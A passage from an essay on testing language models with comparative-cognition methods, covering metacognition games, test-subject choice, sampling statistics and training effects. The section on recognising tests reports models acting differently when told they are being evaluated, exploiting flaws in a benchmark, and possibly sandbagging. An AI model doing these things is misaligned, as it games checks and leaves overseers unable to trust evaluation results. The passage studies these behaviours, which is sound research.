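Ackerman adapted the opt-out test for language models. Each model first answered a set of questions, which served the same purpose as Hampton's compulsory tests. It then played a game in which it could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate. The goal was to get as many right answers for the team as possible. The prompt included the teammate's record on earlier questions.

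The questions came from a set of 447 on scientific reasoning and a set of 500 on general facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. A model that can tell what it doesn't know should pass on the questions it got wrong the first time. But a model might also pass on questions simply because they look difficult. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for each question's subject, length, share of symbols and digits, and human difficulty ratings where these existed. For some models he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

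After these corrections, many of the 17 models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly. The tendency was weak. The highest correlation was 0.3 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), which accounts for about 9 percent (0.3²) of the remaining variation. Few models showed the tendency on all four sets of questions, though newer models generally did better.

One reason for the low scores is that models are often confident and wrong, so whether an answer was right is a poor guide to how sure the model was. Ackerman had a more direct measure for models that disclose their token probabilities. If a model gives the four options probabilities pᵢ, its uncertainty is the entropy

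H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that gives one option 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. Models tended to pass on questions where their entropy had been high, and the best model's score was almost 0.5. Models can't access their final probabilities while choosing a token, so Ackerman suggests that they use an earlier internal signal related to those probabilities.

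The experiment is weaker than Hampton's in one respect, because his monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before they saw it, while the models had the question in front of them. Any sign of difficulty in the question that Ackerman did not measure could account for part of the result. An experimenter could match Hampton's trials without a picture more closely by training a model on invented people, giving a birthplace for half of them and mentioning the others just as often without one. Questions about the two halves would look alike, so the model could decline the right ones only by using what it had or hadn't stored.

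Some models also hardly ever passed, even when the teammate had a perfect record. Ackerman thinks later training may have made them reluctant to defer to anyone, and that this could explain why GPT-5 did poorly. If so, the game placed an auxiliary demand on these models, much as the sunburst maze did on Tolman's rats.

A second experiment, the Second Chance Game, tested whether a model can anticipate its own answers. The model saw a question it had already answered, but not its answer. The prompt told it, sometimes falsely, that the answer had been wrong and asked for a different one. To comply, it had to work out what it would have said. A model may change its answer just because the prompt has changed, so in a control version the prompt said that the earlier response had been "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. The score compares the two rates of change:

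score = (rate when told it was wrong − rate in the control) / (1 − rate in the control)

If a model changes 65 percent of its answers in the game and 30 percent in the control, it keeps 35 percent and 70 percent, so it scores 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5. But a model that picks one of four options at random whenever it is told it was wrong will change its answer 75 percent of the time without anticipating anything. Some models seemed to use strategies that require no self-knowledge. None of the alternatives Ackerman tested could explain the GPT models' success, though that success was also modest.

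Models that did well in one game did not always do well in the other, so assessing their own confidence and predicting their own answers may be separate abilities. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones did better than the older ones, which is a reason to expect current systems to do better still.

### Which subject took the test

A laboratory monkey has one body and one history, but researchers testing a language model have to choose what to count as the subject.

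| Possible subject | What defines it | A claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The parameters after training on text | What a network can learn from predicting text |
| Trained assistant | The parameters after further training on feedback | What users can expect from a chatbot |
| Persona | A character that training or a prompt sets up | How that character tends to behave |
| Single conversation | The text so far | What the model has picked up from this prompt |

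If a base model is given the record of a chess game between two beginners and continues it with a blunder, it may have done exactly what its training rewarded, because beginners blunder. The same network might continue a game between grandmasters with a much better move. A test that used only the beginners' game would then underestimate what the network can do. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe base models as highly capable at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Questioning a base model is therefore a poor way to find out what it represents.

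Assistants follow instructions much better, but researchers disagree about what they are. Pierucci and colleagues report two views from work by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah. In the first, a network learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Researchers can then describe the Assistant's beliefs and goals in roughly human terms. In the second, the network is itself an agent that only plays the part of the Assistant, so researchers might learn little about the agent from the Assistant's beliefs and goals.

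Researchers can test for world models without first deciding whether the subject is the network or the character it is playing. Any internal map of Manhattan is in the network's parameters and activations, whichever character is speaking. But one character's failure is only weak evidence that the network lacks the map, and researchers can reduce the doubt by repeating the test with different roles and instructions. If one character succeeds, that is stronger evidence that the network has the map, because the network must have had some way to produce the success.

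The test subject can also be a larger system that includes the model. Wu discusses systems that solve ARC puzzles by having a model propose programs, which other software checks against the examples and runs. The whole system finds the rule, so its success doesn't show which part of the work the model could have done alone.

### A thousand answers from one model

Researchers can easily ask a model the same question a thousand times, but the answers are like a thousand trials with one monkey. If the model is right 700 times, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000). That figure applies only to how often this model, with these settings, gets this question right, so it does not by itself make the result stronger evidence than a study of 12 macaques.

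The wording of the question matters as well. Suppose the model's success rate varies from one equally good wording to another, with a standard deviation of 15 points around an average of 70 percent. With k wordings and n answers to each, the standard error for the average across wordings is

√(B/k + W/(kn))

Here B is the variance between wordings, 0.15² = 0.0225, and W is the average variance among answers to one wording, 0.1875. A thousand answers to a single wording give a standard error of 15 points. Spreading a thousand answers over 100 wordings, ten for each, reduces it to 2 points.

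Even this result is about one model. Researchers need to test many models to generalize about language models, and these are less independent than they seem. Models from one company often share data and methods, and those from different companies learn from much of the same internet. Ackerman's list of 17 models includes Gemini 2.5 Flash twice, with and without written reasoning, and five models from Anthropic. Testing all 17 gives much better evidence than testing one, but not as much as testing 17 unrelated animals would.

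A single subject is sometimes enough. One network with a working internal board shows that training on lists of moves can produce such a board, just as one ape that passes a well-controlled test shows that the ability exists in its species. A single case doesn't show how common the ability is.

Researchers can copy a language model and start again, which they can't do with an animal. A monkey that has taken a test remembers it, so it can't take a changed version as if for the first time. With a model, researchers can give the same network two prompts that differ in a single word, with no memory of one carrying over to the other. This makes it much easier to attribute a difference in behaviour to that word.

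That advantage lasts only as long as the model is available. Companies withdraw old models, and may change the software around a current one without announcing it. Ackerman gives dated version names for only about half of the models, and one appears as "grok-3-latest", which doesn't identify a fixed version. When a laboratory monkey dies, another team can test other members of its species, but a withdrawn model's successor may differ in its data, size and training. If the successor fails the same test, that doesn't show the original result was wrong.

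Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so researchers can keep and share it. This makes open-weight models much better for replication, even when commercial models are more capable. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend tying any profile of a model to one version and continuing to check for changes.

### Ancestry and habitat

Biologists rarely judge a species from one experiment alone. If chimpanzees have an ability, bonobos are more likely to have it too, because the two share a recent ancestor. Unrelated species can also evolve similar abilities if they face similar problems. A bird that hides food for the winter has to find it again, so researchers expect it to remember places well.

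Inferences based on evolution have only loose counterparts for language models. Two models trained on the same web pages may share an ability because both copied it from people, which is different from two species evolving it separately. A language model also has no evolutionary history that makes simpler mechanisms more likely, so evolutionary arguments for Morgan's canon don't apply to it.

A language model's training might play the role that habitat plays for an animal. In the 2023 paper *Embers of Autoregression*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues proposed predicting a model's strengths and weaknesses from the problem it was trained to solve, predicting the next token of internet text. They expected models to do better when the task is common online and when the correct answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

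"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13 percent when it was an improbable one. GPT-4 was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at a similar calculation with no common use.

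Training, which shapes a language model as a habitat shapes an animal, changed when developers began to reward models for solving problems. In 2024 McCoy's team repeated the tests with OpenAI's o1, which had been trained to reason at length before answering. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but was still more accurate when the answer was a probable piece of text. Both learning to predict text and being rewarded for solving problems seemed to have affected its performance. To predict how a current model will fail, researchers therefore need to consider what its developers rewarded as well as the text it was trained on.

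The conditions in which a language model was trained, like an animal's habitat, tell us more about its likely errors than about its limits. People who say that a model "only predicts the next token" overlook this, a mistake that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Millière and Buckner also distinguish interpolation, in which a model handles cases much like those in its training, from extrapolation, in which it handles cases unlike them. Many sceptics think language models succeed mostly at interpolation.

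A grammar experiment shows how researchers can test this. In a 2025 study cited by Millière and Buckner, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models on text in which every verb stood right next to its subject. The rule "agree with the nearest noun" works throughout such text, but the models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two.

Researchers can choose a small language model's training data to exclude a particular problem, and can check exactly what the data contained. Nobody could do the same with an animal, because it would mean raising a species for thousands of generations in a world without that problem. The contrast with animals is weaker for the largest commercial models, since outsiders seldom know what their training data were.

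### Subjects that recognise a test

Unlike Clever Hans, who did not know that a psychologist was studying him, a language model can often infer from a prompt that someone is evaluating it. Its training data may also include descriptions of the test it is taking.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports one of the main findings of OpenAI's safety report for its November models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026): GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was in an evaluation than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it. Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested will therefore miss some cases.

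This awareness matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the awareness has already affected the results of tests of whether models behave as intended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

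A small experiment from November 2026 shows how to test for the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. In one condition, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
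|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The extra line is a control condition. It should make no difference if a model's behaviour doesn't depend on whether it thinks someone is testing it. The line changed Fable 5.1's behaviour very little and Fable 5.2's a great deal. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a coding benchmark that nobody had designed as a trap, so its good behaviour on many of the trap tasks may not carry over to other work.

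peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from only a few days' work. The line may also have worked partly as a hint that behaviour matters. A version that mentioned a human reviewer but no benchmark could help separate the two explanations.

Awareness of being tested is less of a problem for tests of ability, because a model that tracks a hidden marble only when someone is watching can still track it. But awareness can distort these tests in both directions. A model that recognises the Sally–Anne task may give the answer psychologists expect, which could lead researchers to credit it with an ability it lacks. A model that does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, would lead them to miss an ability it has. An animal may be bored or stubborn, but experimenters don't usually have to consider whether it has worked out what they hope to find.

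The same awareness is also evidence of a world model that includes the testers, but only weak evidence, because a language model could have learned to be careful whenever it sees words like "benchmark", without representing who is testing it or why.

### Borrowed maps

A rat learns a maze by walking through it, whereas a language model learns the streets of Paris from people who have already explored and mapped the city. Some readers may feel that the model's knowledge should count for less because it is secondhand.

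Wu argues that where a representation came from doesn't determine how it can be used. Most people learn most of their concepts from others, and few of us could repeat the surveys behind a street map, but we can still use the map to find a route the surveyors never considered. If researchers know that a system holds an accurate map and searches it by a sound method, they can conclude that it can find the shortest route between any two places on the map, including pairs they never tested.

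How a subject acquired its map matters when we infer whether it can learn a new one. A rat that has learned one maze can probably learn another, but a trained language model such as Othello-GPT no longer has the training algorithm that produced its map.

| What researchers have established | What they would still have to show |
|---|---|
| The system can use a map or rule it has | It can acquire a new one |
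| It can acquire a new rule from a full description | It can find the rule from examples |
| It can find the rule from well-chosen examples | It can choose informative examples itself |
| It can use the new rule in this conversation | It will still have the rule later |

One of Wu's examples shows how much a description can differ from a set of examples. Devices can have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge. The system has six candidate rules, one of which determines which devices belong to a category, and it starts with the rule "trigger and charge". If someone tells it that the rule is now "trigger or gate, and charge", it only has to apply the new rule.

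Now suppose the system has to discover the rule change from examples. The first example, a device with a gate, a shield and a charge but no trigger, belongs to the category. This eliminates four of the six rules, including the old one, and leaves "trigger or gate, and charge" and "at least two of trigger, gate and charge". The second example, a device with only a trigger and a gate, does not belong, which eliminates "at least two of trigger, gate and charge". The two examples are enough to identify the new rule, but a system that can follow instructions perfectly may have no procedure for inferring the rule from them.

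Beckmann and Queloz published their account before Wu, but it suggests a reply. They give more weight to a network's internal mechanisms and distinguish several kinds of understanding, from representing a thing or the current state of the world to grasping a principle that connects many facts. Their evidence for the last kind includes the small network that learned clock-style addition. The version Wu discusses was trained on 30 percent of the possible sums on a clock with 113 hours and got the rest right using a general method. Researchers identified this method, then disrupted it to confirm that the network relied on it. On this view, researchers should credit the network with understanding because of how it works, wherever its training data came from.

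Wu agrees about the addition network, so the two accounts conflict less than they might seem to. Beckmann and Queloz also separate crystallised understanding, which a network already has after training, from fluid understanding, which would let it find a new principle while solving a problem. This distinction is close to Wu's distinction between using a rule and acquiring one. Beckmann and Queloz's evidence for fluid understanding comes from ARC puzzles rather than from the addition network.

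Studying a language model's mechanisms could also show whether it can make maps. A model's parameters stay fixed while someone uses it, but its activations change with every token, and those changes can amount to learning. Wu cites a 2023 study by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, which showed that attention layers can carry out steps equivalent to training a small model on the examples in a prompt. Finding a similar procedure that builds maps inside a language model would be good evidence that the model can make them.

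There is already some evidence that models can build a representation from a description. In Qin and colleagues' mosaic experiments, models placed unfamiliar people in a family after reading how they were related. A harder test would be to give a model only a record of journeys through an invented town, without stating which streets connect, and then close a road.
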